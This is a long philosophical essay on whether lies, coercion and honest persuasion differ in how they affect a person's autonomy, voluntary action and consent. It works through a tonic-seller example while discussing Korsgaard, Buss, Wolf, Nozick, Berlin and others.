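In a passage that Mahon quotes, Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, concludes that force and lies are "the most fundamental forms of wrongdoing". A person needs power over her own actions and knowledge of what is going on to decide for herself whether to contribute to someone else's end. Force takes away that power and lies take away that knowledge, so in either case she "does not get to decide".

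The liar and the adviser differ fairly clearly in what they let Mara decide. If Ben honestly offers her a tonic that works, she can see that he wants her money in return and decide whether to go along, but if he lies about a useless tonic, she never gets to decide whether to buy a useless one. Korsgaard's second condition is more plausible if it concerns what the other person is using Mara for. It can't require her to know everything relevant to her purchase, since nobody ever does. Sarah Buss would still object that Mara makes her own choice.

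Some philosophers classify lying as a kind of coercion. Sissela Bok writes that deceit and violence can both "coerce people into acting against their will", and Svendsen calls lying a form of coercion because it transfers power to the liar. Mahon disagrees, partly on the basis of Aristotle's distinctions between kinds of action. A person carried off by kidnappers contributes nothing to what happens. A person who obeys a tyrant to save his family does act, but out of fear. Someone who gives a sick man a drink to save him, and unwittingly kills him with it, acts from ignorance. Mahon counts only the first two as coerced, and he thinks that victims of deception resemble the third. Contract law likewise treats fraud and duress as separate grounds for escaping an agreement.

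He seems to be right about this. A threat works because the victim knows about it, while a lie works only if she doesn't. If Mara learned that Ben was lying, she would have no reason to do as he wants, but a robber's victim who fully understands her situation still has good reason to hand over her purse. Calling both women coerced would obscure this difference, and we don't need to do so to say that someone else controls them both.

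Mahon also argues that deception is morally worse than coercion when the two do equal harm. A bank teller with a gun to her head knows that she is carrying out the robber's will, and she may get a chance to resist. Someone who gives a con artist money for a new church roof doesn't know that there is anything to resist, and may even help the fraud. Mahon concludes that deception is the most complete way of treating a person merely as a means. In a footnote, Korsgaard similarly suggests that someone who uses force ignores the victim's reason, while a liar makes use of it, since lying to a being without reason would achieve nothing.

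The comparison is less one-sided, though, when we ask how much control each of them gives. A lie can give total control while it lasts, because the victim doesn't try to escape. But one conversation with a pharmacist could end Ben's control over Mara, whereas no amount of information will free the teller while the gun is pointing at her. Ben also depends on what Mara already wants. His lie about migraines wouldn't work on a customer who never had them, while a robber can use the same threat on almost anyone.

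Mahon's other argument concerns consent. He adapts a case from the philosopher Joseph Betz, in which police have surrounded a house with a fugitive murderer inside. Betz thinks that they may storm the house and kill him if he fights back, but may not lure him out by falsely promising not to prosecute. Mahon's explanation is that everyone, including the fugitive, can agree that force may be used on anyone who threatens innocent lives. But he says that nobody can agree to be deceived about a particular matter, because the deception would then fail, or to be deceived in general, because that would destroy the trust on which deception depends.

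The first half of this is convincing, but the second is doubtful. Poker players agree in advance that anyone may bluff, and bluffs still work because no player knows which bets are bluffs. We could also all agree that people may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. A murderer who knew of this rule would trust people less, but he might still be fooled. Coercion is similar, since people accept a general rule about when the police may use force without agreeing to each use of it. Mara could never have agreed to Ben's particular lie at the time he tells it and with full knowledge of what he is doing, but she could agree to his honest demonstration on those terms, and it would persuade her just as well.

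## Whether a deceived person's choice is still her own

Even if Ben controls Mara by lying to her, she is the one who decides to buy the tonic. She acts for a reason, and nobody rushes her. Most of the dispute about whether such a decision is really hers concerns autonomy, but it builds on a much older discussion of voluntary action.

### Force, ignorance and regret

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people act involuntarily when they act under compulsion or because of ignorance. Ben's lie doesn't compel Mara. A compelled person contributes nothing to what happens, but Mara walks to the shop and takes out her purse herself.

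Aristotle holds that ignorance makes an action involuntary only if it concerns the particular circumstances of that action. A person can be wrong about what he is doing, whom he is doing it to, what instrument he is using or what the action will achieve. He may think that a pointed spear has a protective button on its tip, or that a fatal drink will save the person he gives it to. Mara makes this kind of mistake when she takes a useless liquid for a remedy. Aristotle doesn't extend the excuse to people who are wrong about what is worth pursuing. If Ben had persuaded Mara that health doesn't matter, and she had stopped looking after herself, Aristotle would not count her neglect as involuntary.

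Aristotle adds that everything done by reason of ignorance is "not voluntary", but that it is "involuntary" only if it causes the agent pain and regret. Suppose Mara learns the truth after a year. If it dismays her, her purchases of the tonic were involuntary, but if she doesn't mind, perhaps because she has come to like the taste, they were merely not voluntary. This seems odd, because her later feelings can't change what she did. It makes more sense to treat the regret as evidence that the purchases went against something she already wanted. On that reading, they are involuntary even if she never finds out, as long as the truth would have dismayed her.

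Aristotle's test separates the lie from the truth, because after an honest demonstration Mara knows the relevant particulars and so buys voluntarily. But if Ben sincerely believed in his useless tonic, she would be ignorant of the same facts and have the same reason for regret, so the test doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Aristotle also says that people are responsible for ignorance that comes from drunkenness or carelessness, so it might matter whether Mara could easily have checked, but that concerns her conduct and not Ben's.

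Modern philosophers usually draw a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they hold that moral responsibility requires enough control over the action, also called the freedom condition, and enough knowledge of what one is doing. If Mara gives the tonic to a neighbour and it makes him ill, her excuse is that she didn't know what was in it, not that she lacked control over what she gave him. On this view, Ben's lie can excuse her without reducing her free will.

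### Buss's argument

In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), Sarah Buss argues that deception need not undermine autonomy either. Two of her critics, Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out the main argument as follows:

1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
2. Deception does not prevent her from making such a choice.
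3. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

Mara fits both premises. She thinks her migraines justify buying a cure, she thinks the tonic is one, and she buys it. Ben's plan even depends on her doing this.

The argument is attractive because people do seem to remain autonomous even when they are wrong about a good deal. Columbus was wrong to think he might reach India by sailing west, but it was still his decision to go. *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance*, an article on health policy, gives a similar example. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them, while Catholics accept transfusions because they believe it doesn't. At least one group must be wrong, but it would be strange to conclude that its members don't make their own medical decisions.

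Buss also criticises the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, who wrote that deception makes people act on desires that are not theirs "all the way down". Buss replies that if this means something external caused the desire, then hardly any desire is a person's own. Everyone who falls in love, for example, does so under someone else's influence. Ben's honest demonstration would also fail this test, because it causes Mara's desire to buy the tonic. Martin and Strudler agree that the causal test is hopeless but doubt that Herman had it in mind.

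Buss also argues that an autonomous person could agree to be deceived, which answers the objection that deception conflicts with autonomy because no autonomous person would agree to it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she describes manipulation and deception as "often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example is courtship. People who hope to be loved hide their faults and pretend to be less interested than they are. Someone can govern her own life and still be glad that people do this.

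Todd Long similarly argues in *Information Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that someone who receives false information still assesses it with her own reasoning, so the manipulation doesn't by itself stop her from being responsible for what she does. This fits the division between control and knowledge, because Mara may have an excuse for a particular result while still controlling what she buys.

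The courtship example proves less than Buss's main argument would. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, which Buss discusses, Johannes pretends to love Cordelia and abandons her once she has fallen in love with him. Martin and Strudler contrast Johannes and Cordelia with Beatrice and Benedick in Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, who pretend to scorn each other until their friends trick each of them into thinking the other is desperately in love. Beatrice and Benedick are playing the same game, and both want what it leads to. Martin and Strudler also imagine a friend who invents a reason to bring a man to the airport, where the man's wife is arriving home from military service in Iraq.

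They suggest that deception doesn't violate a person's autonomy if the deceiver reasonably sees it as for that person's sake, isn't trying to correct a defect in the person, and aims at a good that the person will share and that depends on the deception. The surprise at the airport meets these conditions. Ben's lie doesn't, because he tells it for his own profit and nothing good for Mara depends on her being fooled. She could welcome flirting and surprise parties and still object to what Ben does.

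### The misinformed ruler

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives a counterexample to Buss's first premise. A ruler has excellent self-control and reasons well from his own values about how to run the country, but his staff systematically give him false reports about it. He sees every decree he signs as justified. Yet he doesn't really govern, because his staff can get him to sign whatever they like by choosing the right reports.

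A defender of Buss could reply that ruling a country requires some success in the world, whereas ruling oneself requires only making up one's own mind. But Mara was trying to do something about her migraines, not just reach a decision about them. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen cites Mele in support of a further condition, that an autonomous agent should be suitably competent at getting relevant information about the world, her options and their consequences. Even this may not be enough, since being very good at assessing reports won't help the ruler if all the reports he can get are false.

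The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another reply to Buss. False beliefs about means may leave a person's values and reasoning intact, but they make her less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, which is plausibly a loss of some form of autonomy. Mara chose to seek relief, but the lie led her to choose the wrong means.

However, bad luck can defeat a person's ends too. If a careful chemist sells Mara a good medicine but her bottle comes from a spoiled batch, she gets no relief either. It is disputed whether this makes her less autonomous. Martin and Strudler think false beliefs can reduce autonomy, whatever their source. They describe someone who falls into a vat by accident, loses his body and has a machine feed experiences to his brain. He thinks he is choosing and eating pancakes every morning. Nobody has deceived him, but they think his choice of pancakes is less autonomous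 than it seems. In their view, deeper errors about a choice reduce its autonomy more, unless the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. On this view, Columbus chose autonomously because he knew he might be wrong.

The article on informed consent argues, by contrast, that a false belief does not make a decision less autonomous. Its example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knows raccoons only from Disney cartoons, and thinks they are a few inches long. When he first sees normal-sized raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. If his false belief made this decision less autonomous, then whether Seamus was directing himself would depend partly on the size of raccoons. The article rejects this because self-direction should depend on facts about Seamus, or at least on facts that involve his state of mind.

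But the same article accepts that deception reduces autonomy. It compares three doctors who each prescribe a drug for high blood pressure to a patient who would refuse it if he knew that it had sexual side effects:

- One doctor knows about the side effects and denies them so that the patient will take the drug.
- Another sincerely believes that there are none.
- Another knows about them but is too lazy to correct an incomplete list. She doesn't care whether the patient takes the drug, and she would tell him the truth if he asked.

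Each patient acts on the same false belief. According to the article, only the patient who was lied to loses autonomy, because only the lying doctor intentionally controls what her patient decides.

If the staff of Mele's ruler were honest but hopelessly incompetent, his decrees might turn out just as badly as if they had lied to him. In one sense he still wouldn't be governing, because his decisions would no longer serve his ends, but nobody else would be governing in his place. Staff who lie replace his judgement about what to do with their own, and this control makes the lie worse than the mistake. Lies and honest mistakes can both reduce autonomy if it requires some success in pursuing one's ends, but only lies reduce it if it requires just that nobody else directs one's choices.

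Martin and Strudler explain how a liar gains this control. Because Cordelia trusts Johannes, she accepts what he tells her without scepticism, which lets him control the part of her decision that depends on it. She might trust an honest suitor just as much, but he wouldn't use that trust to make her decision for her.

### Lies about means and changes of ends

When Ben lies about the tonic, he uses a goal that Mara already has, but other influences change a person's goals. In an example from Martin and Strudler, a man loves dogs, but his wife, a neuroscientist, hates them. She secretly implants in him just the desires he needs to wholeheartedly give his schnauzer to the pound.

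Martin and Strudler compare what the dog owner and the man in the vat could do if they learned the truth. The man in the vat couldn't go on choosing to eat pancakes, because he would know there weren't any. But the dog owner might still want to give the dog away. How he came to want this should disturb him, but he may have no other values that would lead him to reject the desire. Martin and Strudler think he should be perplexed about which choice would really be his own.

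Mara's position is clearer. She wants relief, so she will stop buying the tonic if someone tells her it is useless. If Ben had instead implanted a desire to collect tonic bottles, she might learn what he had done and carry on collecting. The lie is less invasive in one way, since it leaves her values alone. But that also makes it easier to show that the lie made her act against her own will, because those values give her a reason to reject the purchase. If Ben had changed her values, we would first have to decide which of them are hers.

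Lies can also change what people want for its own sake. Suppose Ben falsely tells Mara that her sister mocks her behind her back, and Mara stops wanting to see her sister. If Mara learned the truth within a week, she would probably want to see her again. If she learned it after ten years of resentment, she might not. In that case the lie would have changed her ends, and correcting her false belief would no longer be enough to change them back.

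### Intentional purchases and invalid consent

The dispute about autonomy has practical consequences because many people think consent must be autonomous to be valid. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, writing with Nancy King, define an autonomous action as one that a person performs intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. An action is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Consent requires a substantial degree of both, though neither has to be complete. According to the article on informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp hold that relevant false beliefs make an action "less than fully autonomous".

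By these standards, Mara buys the tonic intentionally but doesn't adequately understand what she is doing. She is also under a controlling influence, because Ben is manipulating the information she relies on. If he had made an honest mistake, she would still lack adequate understanding, but she wouldn't be under a controlling influence. A follower of Buss could agree that both problems matter for consent but deny that they make the choice any less Mara's own.

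Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) treats defective belief as one way in which consent can fail, along with coercion and incapacity. The debate over whether addicted patients can consent to receive their drug is about incapacity. Feinberg compared these failures to excuses, because compulsion or ignorance can excuse someone who does harm and can also prevent a victim's apparent consent from counting against her. He thought voluntariness comes in degrees and that a choice should be voluntary enough for the purpose at hand, with a higher standard when the possible harm is grave or irreversible. A patient who asks for a dangerous drug believing it is harmless has not voluntarily accepted the danger, though she may have if she knew the risk and wanted the drug anyway.

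This approach sets a higher standard for an operation than for a cheap bottle of tonic. But even if the stakes are low, Ben can't fairly rely on consent he got by lying. Whether Mara needs protection from her own mistake is a separate question from whether Ben may hold her to the bargain.

Mara's purchase was intentional under the description "buying this bottle" but not under the description "buying a useless bottle", though both were true of it. Because she did intend to buy the bottle, contract law generally treats a sale like hers, induced by fraud, as voidable, not void. The sale takes effect, but the victim can cancel it and get her money back, or let it stand. If Ben had instead had her sign a contract for a lifetime's supply by telling her it was a receipt, and she had no reasonable chance to discover what it was, there would ordinarily be no contract, because she never meant to make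 one.

Mara's later attitude therefore matters in law somewhat as regret does for Aristotle, except that she has to act on it. The law also gives some weight to a seller's honest mistakes. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a buyer can cancel if she justifiably relied on a seller's false statement that was fraudulent or material. A statement is material, roughly, if it would be likely to sway a reasonable person. If Ben sincerely believed in the tonic, Mara could still cancel, because whether a remedy works is plainly material. If he lied, she could cancel even over a detail that would have swayed few other buyers, as long as she justifiably relied on it.

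### Which false beliefs matter

Tom Dougherty gives a similarly personal test for consent to sex. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), he argues that each person decides which features of an encounter matter to her. If a lie conceals a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have led her to refuse, she hasn't validly consented, even if other people would consider the fact trivial. He therefore rejects the common view that only lies about especially important matters, such as who someone is, invalidate consent.

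The article on informed consent discusses another of Dougherty's examples. Courtney is unwilling to store anything that once belonged to a dictator. Candace asks her to store some antique skis and conceals that they were Stalin's, so Courtney doesn't validly consent. If Candace doesn't know whose skis they were either, she is blameless, but Courtney's state of mind is the same. If consent depends on the attitudes of the person giving it, then Courtney hasn't validly consented here either. For Mara, the fact that the tonic doesn't work is a deal-breaker whether Ben is lying or mistaken.

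One objection is that this test invalidates too much consent. Suppose a woman agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom she prefers, would also have gone out with her. Jack's availability would have been a deal-breaker, but it is absurd to say she didn't consent. If ignorance of better alternatives always invalidated consent, few people would have validly accepted a job or rented a flat. The article therefore counts only deal-breakers about what a person consents to, including its history, and excludes facts about the alternatives.

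This restriction protects ordinary agreements, but it doesn't account for every lie. Suppose Ben accurately describes his tonic, which works moderately well, but falsely says that the pharmacy has stopped selling a better medicine. Mara understands what she is buying, so she consents under the restricted test. Still, it seems wrong for Ben to hold her to the purchase. On the article's account, consent in such cases is genuine but not authoritative, because it resulted from deception.

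This seems right, and the reverse can also happen. The article describes a patient who believes that nobody should ever intentionally break human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking it involves only a tube down her throat, and her doctor doesn't realise she has misunderstood. She doesn't consent to the incision, although nobody has steered her decision. Ben steers Mara's decision with both of his lies. His original lie does this by giving her a false idea of what she is buying, while the lie about the pharmacy leaves her with an accurate idea of the tonic.

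## Why being moved by the truth might leave a person free

Ben's honest demonstration may leave Mara as little room to decide differently as his lie does. If she sees the tonic relieve her migraines week after week, she can't help believing that it works, and since she wants relief and can afford it, she will buy it. Many philosophers have held that this kind of necessity does not reduce freedom. If they are right, the second claim in the puzzle about Mara is true because of the kind of cause that leads to her decision, not because evidence influences her less strongly than a lie.

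### Descartes and Locke on indifference

René Descartes discusses this kind of necessity in the Fourth Meditation (1641), where he tries to explain how people can make mistakes if a good God created them. He first describes free will as the power to affirm something or deny it. He then says that it consists instead in not feeling determined by any external force. He doesn't have to be equally inclined to both sides to be free. He says that the more he inclines to one side because he clearly knows that truth and goodness lie there, "the more freely do I choose and embrace it".

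Descartes calls indifference, the state of having no reason to prefer either side, "the lowest grade of liberty". It comes from not knowing enough. He thinks someone who always saw clearly what was true and good would be entirely free, though never indifferent. Suppose Mara has to choose between two unmarked bottles, only one of which relieves migraines. If she finds out which one it is, she stops being indifferent, but it would be odd to call her less free.

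Descartes describes free will both as the power to go either way and as not being determined by an external force. John Cottingham's *Cartesian Autonomy*, building on Anthony Kenny's analysis, discusses how hard these descriptions are to combine. A truth too clear to resist seems to take away the power to go either way, though no external force is involved. On this picture, Cottingham writes, the will works properly when it "passively and indeed automatically acquiesces" in the truth. In a letter of 1645, Descartes allowed that we can hold back from an evident truth if we think doing so is a good way to affirm our freedom, but even then we are following something that seems good to us.

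Locke dealt with the difficulty by arguing that a free man must have the power to act either way but needn't be indifferent between the two. A man can lift his hand to his head or let it rest, and lacking either power would be a defect. Locke says it would be just as great a defect to have no preference even when he saw a blow coming that his hand could stop. If freedom means breaking loose from reason, he writes, then "madmen and fools are the only freemen". He supposes that angels choose the good more steadily than we do and are no less free.

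Locke thought that the most pressing uneasiness usually moves the will, so people don't automatically do what they judge best. His example is a drunkard who sees his health and money going and admits that sobriety would be better, but goes back to the tavern at the usual hour because he misses his drinking companions. Locke held that people are free because they can generally hold off acting on a desire while they examine it. He concedes that extreme pain or a violent passion can take this power away.

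Mara's craving might do this too. Ben's lie leaves her free to examine her desire for as long as she likes, but he has tampered with the evidence, so Locke's remedy of thinking longer may not help.

### Wolf's asymmetry

Susan Wolf gave the idea its best-known modern form. Wolf (1980) argues in *Asymmetrical freedom* that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free in the sense that moral responsibility requires, even if her action was determined. Someone who does the wrong thing is free in this sense only if she could have done otherwise.

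Wolf begins with the common view that people aren't responsible for what they couldn't help doing. This is persuasive for a kleptomaniac's thefts, but much less so for good actions. When we say that a gentle man couldn't hurt a fly, we mean it as praise. When a friend brings a present and says "I couldn't resist", this is evidence of a strong friendship, not a weak will.

Wolf then asks what it would be like if nothing psychological determined a person's choices. Such a person could act against her reasons even when they all pointed one way and she knew it. She could, for instance, put her hand in a fire for no reason. Wolf thinks nobody has any reason to want this ability. When we imagine someone acting well, we imagine that good reasons determine what she cares about, which in turn determines what she does.

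Wolf derives the asymmetry from a single condition: the person could have done otherwise *if there had been good and sufficient reason to*. Someone who acts well had no such reason, so she can meet the condition even if her actual reasons left her only one course, as long as she could have acted differently had her reasons been different. But someone who acts badly did have such a reason, so she meets the condition only if she actually could have done otherwise.

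Buying a tonic hardly deserves praise or blame, but we can apply the same condition to it. After the honest demonstration, Mara has good reason to buy the tonic, and she could stop buying it if it stopped working. If she craves the laced tonic, she has good reason to stop now, and her freedom depends on whether she can. The case of the lie is less clear. The tonic's uselessness is a good reason not to buy it, and Mara can act on reasons like that, but Ben has hidden this one from her. Whether she "could have done otherwise" depends on whether we mean her general capacity to act on such reasons or her chance to use it here.

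### Nozick on tracking

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick says the worst thing about determinism is that we seem to be "merely the playthings of external forces", which troubles him more than the possibility that it might make punishment unfair. Randomness would be no better, since a person would then be just a place where things happen.

Nozick would have preferred an account on which nothing determines a free choice in advance. He suggests that when someone weighs up reasons, she gives each one a weight by deciding, rather than discovering how much it already weighs. The reasons she acts on cause her action, but she could have decided differently, and then other reasons would have caused a different action. In his Harvard lecture notes *Phil. 169* (2019), Selim Berker asks what the cause is supposed to be. If it is the reason itself, such as the fact that the tonic works, then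 nobody who acts on a false belief can be free, because there is no such fact to cause anything. If it is the person's *accepting* the reason, we can ask what caused her to accept it, and the original problem returns.

The first answer to Berker's dilemma would give a very simple explanation of why the lie makes Mara unfree, but it would also imply that she would be equally unfree if Ben had been honestly mistaken. On the second answer, the lie and the truth work in the same way.

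Nozick gave up this account because he doubted that it made free choices non-arbitrary. In his second-best proposal, he accepted determinism and borrowed from his theory of knowledge. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick held that a person knows something only if her belief tracks the truth, meaning that she would hold it if it were true and wouldn't if it were false. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock fails this test, because the clock would have shown the same time an hour later. We don't mind if the facts cause our beliefs, since that is how our beliefs come to track them. Nozick asked whether actions could track what is right or best in the same way.

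A simple version would require that a person wouldn't do the action if it weren't right, and would if it were. But suppose two charities are equally good. Someone who gives to one of them might easily have given to the other, and this is no defect. So "right" can't mean "permitted" in both halves of the test. It can't mean "mandatory" in both either, because someone who gives from duty might reasonably still give if the gift became optional. Nozick therefore requires two things:

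- If the action weren't permitted, she wouldn't do it.
- If it were mandatory, she would do it.

In applying the test, we change ordinary facts but keep morality the same. For example, we ask what a donor would do if the charity were a fraud. Nozick also saw that motive matters. Someone might do her duty after careful moral thought, but if the action had been wrong, she would never have considered whether it was right and would have gone ahead anyway. In Berker's reconstruction, we therefore hold her motive fixed and ask what she would do if she considered the action from that motive in the changed situation.

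### Pettit and Smith on belief and desire

In *Freedom in Belief and Desire* (1996), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith approach freedom through conversation. When two people seriously discuss whether something is true, each assumes that the other ought to believe certain things given the evidence, and can recognise this and respond to it. Otherwise there would be no point in offering evidence. Pettit and Smith think that treating someone in this way means treating her as a free thinker.

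Free thought in this sense doesn't require the power to believe whatever one likes. Mara needn't be able to think the tonic useless while it is plainly curing her, as long as she would have thought it useless if the evidence had pointed that way. She can overlook evidence and still be a free thinker, provided she has the capacity to take it in.

Pettit and Smith extend the argument to desire. When people discuss what to do, they also assume that the other person can recognise what is worth wanting and come to want it. Pettit and Smith call this kind of freedom *orthonomy*, or rule by the right, in contrast to autonomy. If Mara's craving persists when she can see no good reason to satisfy it, the craving resembles a superstition she can't shake off.

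The argument may not extend from beliefs to desires. A belief can be true or false, but many philosophers deny that anything makes a desire correct in the same way. We don't need to settle this for Mara's case, because she already wants relief and the only question is whether the tonic provides it.

### Three questions about Mara's purchase

For each version of the story, we can ask whether Mara would still buy the tonic if it didn't relieve migraines, if Ben no longer wanted her to buy it, or if she learned all the facts. To make the comparison fair, suppose Ben uses the same methods after changing his mind. If he is honest, he tells her only what is true. If he is a liar, he tells her whatever will make her stop. If he has laced the tonic, he asks her to stop but leaves the bottles on sale.

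| How Ben gets her to buy | Would she buy if the tonic didn't work? | Would she buy if Ben wanted her to stop? | Would she buy if she knew everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful demonstration | No | Yes | Yes |
| A lie about a useless tonic | Yes | No | No |
| An addictive drug | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The answers for the lie are the reverse of those for the truth. Once Mara craves the tonic, whether she buys it no longer depends on its merits or on Ben's wishes, and even Ben may be unable to stop her. The last answer is only "probably" because knowing the facts might help her resist the craving.

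The table shows what Ben could do, which isn't always what he is doing. If he told the lie and then lost interest in Mara, she would go on buying without him. The answers for the truthful version also assume that he wouldn't have faked the demonstration if the tonic had failed. If the tonic is useless, his accurate report of the one favourable trial out of ten gives the same three answers as the lie, so the pattern doesn't depend on anyone saying something false. Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo have used related ideas about reasons to explain what manipulation is.

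Suppose the tonic works, but Ben hypnotises Mara into believing it does instead of showing her. She has a true belief and gets what she wants, and she would still buy the tonic if she learned everything. But she would also buy it if it were useless, and she would stop if Ben hypnotised her out of the belief. Her belief is true only by luck, like the belief of the person with the stopped clock.

The case is harder if the hypnotist is more scrupulous, testing every remedy and implanting only beliefs he has found to be true. Mara's purchases then depend on whether the remedies work, just as they do after the honest demonstration, although she has assessed nothing. Descartes would have to take this case seriously, because he says that he chooses no less freely when God disposes his thoughts from within. God, unlike Ben, can't be wrong. But if someone else does all the tracking of the truth, it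 is hard to see how that tracking makes Mara free.

Pettit and Smith can explain what is missing, because they ask whether she herself can respond to evidence. If the tonic lost its effect next month, she would notice and change her mind if a demonstration had convinced her, but after hypnosis she might go on believing in it through one migraine after another. Relying on a good doctor also means letting someone else do the checking, but a patient can ask questions and stop trusting the doctor if the treatment fails.

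A different problem arises if Ben is honest but mistaken when he tells Mara that a useless tonic works. She buys it, and would stop if she learned the facts. But she would still buy it if Ben wanted her to stop, because he thinks it works and wouldn't tell her otherwise.

Anyone who explains freedom by responsiveness to reasons must therefore say which reasons they mean. If the reasons are facts about the tonic, an honest mistake makes Mara as unfree as a lie. If they are whatever her evidence supports, the lie doesn't make her unfree, because she responds well to her evidence. We can distinguish the lie from the mistake only by asking what would happen if Ben changed his mind, and that question is about freedom from control.

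Finally, suppose Mara knows that the tonic works and that without it she will spend the week in bed, but she spends the money on lottery tickets. Descartes might say that she no longer had the truth clearly in view, and Locke that the excitement of the draw moved her more than a migraine that hadn't started. Either way, she isn't tracking what is best, so if free action had to track value, she wouldn't be free. That seems wrong if she was capable of walking past the lottery counter. Wolf, like Pettit and Smith, avoids this result by asking what she could have done. Freedom is more plausibly the capacity to respond to reasons than success in responding to them, because a person can have the capacity and still choose badly.

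### Whether this is really freedom

An incompatibilist will say that a choice determined by good reasons is still determined. *Freedom and Reason*, an essay on Wolf's view, raises the familiar demands that a free agent have alternative courses of action and be the ultimate source of what they do. Wolf rejects both demands and asks why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than truth and goodness.

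Wolf's reply answers the demand for alternatives better than the demand for an ultimate source. Mara may not care about being able to reject a good remedy for no reason, but she may care a great deal about whether her judgement ultimately came from her. If her upbringing made her sensible and someone else's made him reckless, neither chose to be that way. Wolf would accept that Mara can deserve credit for acting well while he may not deserve blame for acting badly, but others will find this unfair. Still, the incompatibilist's objection gives no more reason to doubt a person's freedom when the truth moves her than when a lie does.

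Another objection is that this approach makes freedom depend on being right. Berker asks why only right actions would be free, and points out that nobody is tempted to treat Nozick's theory of knowledge as a theory of free belief. He thinks Nozick had instead found an account of moral worth, which is what makes an action deserve credit beyond being right. Nozick came close to agreeing when he concluded that tracking value was "something we might be happy to have, but not free will".

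This objection is serious for tracking but less serious for Wolf, who allows that people can do wrong freely if they were able to do right. Her difficulty is in saying what that ability requires. Cases of a type that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 suggest that people can be to blame even if they weren't able to do right. Suppose a man decides for his own reasons to steal Mara's purse. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would have made him steal it if he had wavered, but he doesn't waver and the device does nothing. He couldn't have avoided the theft, yet he seems as much to blame as any other thief.

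If that is right, Wolf's requirement for wrong actions is too strict. Her defenders could reply that the thief still has an ordinary capacity to understand why he shouldn't steal, which the idle device doesn't affect. That reply keeps the link between freedom and reasons but drops the requirement that he could have done otherwise. The other half of the asymmetry is better supported. Erasmus Mayr defends a restricted version, arguing that responsibility for praiseworthy actions can't generally presuppose that the person could have acted otherwise. He bases this on a distinction between two roles of moral norms, determining whether an action is right and guiding people's deliberation.

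### Berlin's warning about the rational self

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin raised a political objection to the idea that people are free when reason governs them. Those who accept this idea may be tempted to divide each person into a rational self, which they take to be her real self, and a lower self of passing impulses. A ruler who thinks he knows what is rational can then claim to know what her real self wants. If she resists him, he can say that only her lower self is resisting and that he makes her free by forcing her to obey.

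Berlin accepted that forcing people to do things for their own good is sometimes justified, as when the goal is justice or public health. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion, since they would have agreed if they had been wiser. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if she were different as what she actually chooses.

A natural reply is that coercion doesn't produce the kind of freedom that Descartes or Wolf describes. If a guard makes Mara swallow an effective medicine, she does what reason recommends, but because of the guard. Like the child made to eat her broccoli, she loses some self-determination. Even if force made her more rational, she would still have lost options and come under someone else's control.

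Berlin's warning is harder to dismiss when the ruler uses lies. Suppose a kindly pharmacist knows that a medicine would relieve Mara's migraines. She distrusts it, so he tells her that it is an old herbal recipe from her grandmother's village, and she takes it willingly. He wouldn't have said this if the medicine didn't work, so her action tracks what is good for her. She might even be glad he lied if she learned everything. But he has done the judging, and she is acting on a reason that doesn't exist. If we call her free because reason recommends the outcome, we make the mistake Berlin described. The defence works only if it requires that Mara herself be able to see the reasons and respond to them, and leaves her free to get them wrong.

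### Unwelcome knowledge

In *From Hope and Fear Set Free* (1964), Berlin also questioned whether knowledge always increases freedom. The Stoics and Spinoza thought it did. They held that ignorance and irrational passions enslave people, and that understanding oneself and the world makes a person freer. On their view, a person who sees why something must happen stops struggling against it and no longer feels it as an obstacle.

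Berlin agreed that knowledge can liberate, since someone who discovers the source of an irrational fear may be able to overcome it. But he thought the Stoics had confused freedom with peace of mind. Pettit explains in *The instability of freedom as noninterference* that, for a person to be free, Berlin required every option to be accessible, whether or not the person prefers it. So someone who learns that a door is locked and stops wanting to go through it is no freer than Flew's contented prisoner.

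Berlin also argued that knowledge can create some possibilities and remove others, since some abilities may depend on not knowing certain things. He later mentioned writers such as Dostoevsky whose art he thought came from their wounds, and wondered what they would have written if a competent psychoanalyst had treated them. He also said that a person's knowledge that he has cancer is useful but doesn't liberate him.

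Suppose Mara's doctor tells her that her headaches come from an inoperable tumour and that she has a few months to live. The tumour has taken away most of her future, and would have done so even if she had never heard of it. The news takes away other things, such as the untroubled summer she could have had. If dread stops her from working or sleeping, she may lose more options, along with some of the calm that Locke thought people need to examine their desires. But she can now plan her last months, which she couldn't do while she thought she had forty years. She can settle her affairs, visit her sister and stop spending money on Ben's tonic.

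These gains may not always outweigh the losses. If the doctor had falsely told Mara that she had ordinary migraines, she might have finished a novel that she will now abandon. So information can reduce someone's freedom, at least if we count her options. But a doctor who lies decides for Mara what she will plan for, while one who tells her the truth leaves this to her, however little she can do about the tumour. If she has said that she would rather not hear a prognosis, though, even an honest doctor overrules her by giving one, and its accuracy doesn't excuse him.

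## How true statements can be used to steer a choice

Someone who says only true things still chooses which ones to say and how to put them. Ben describes only the one favourable trial out of ten because he wants Mara to keep buying every week. A doctor who tells her everything he knows about her illness, by contrast, leaves her to decide what to do about it.

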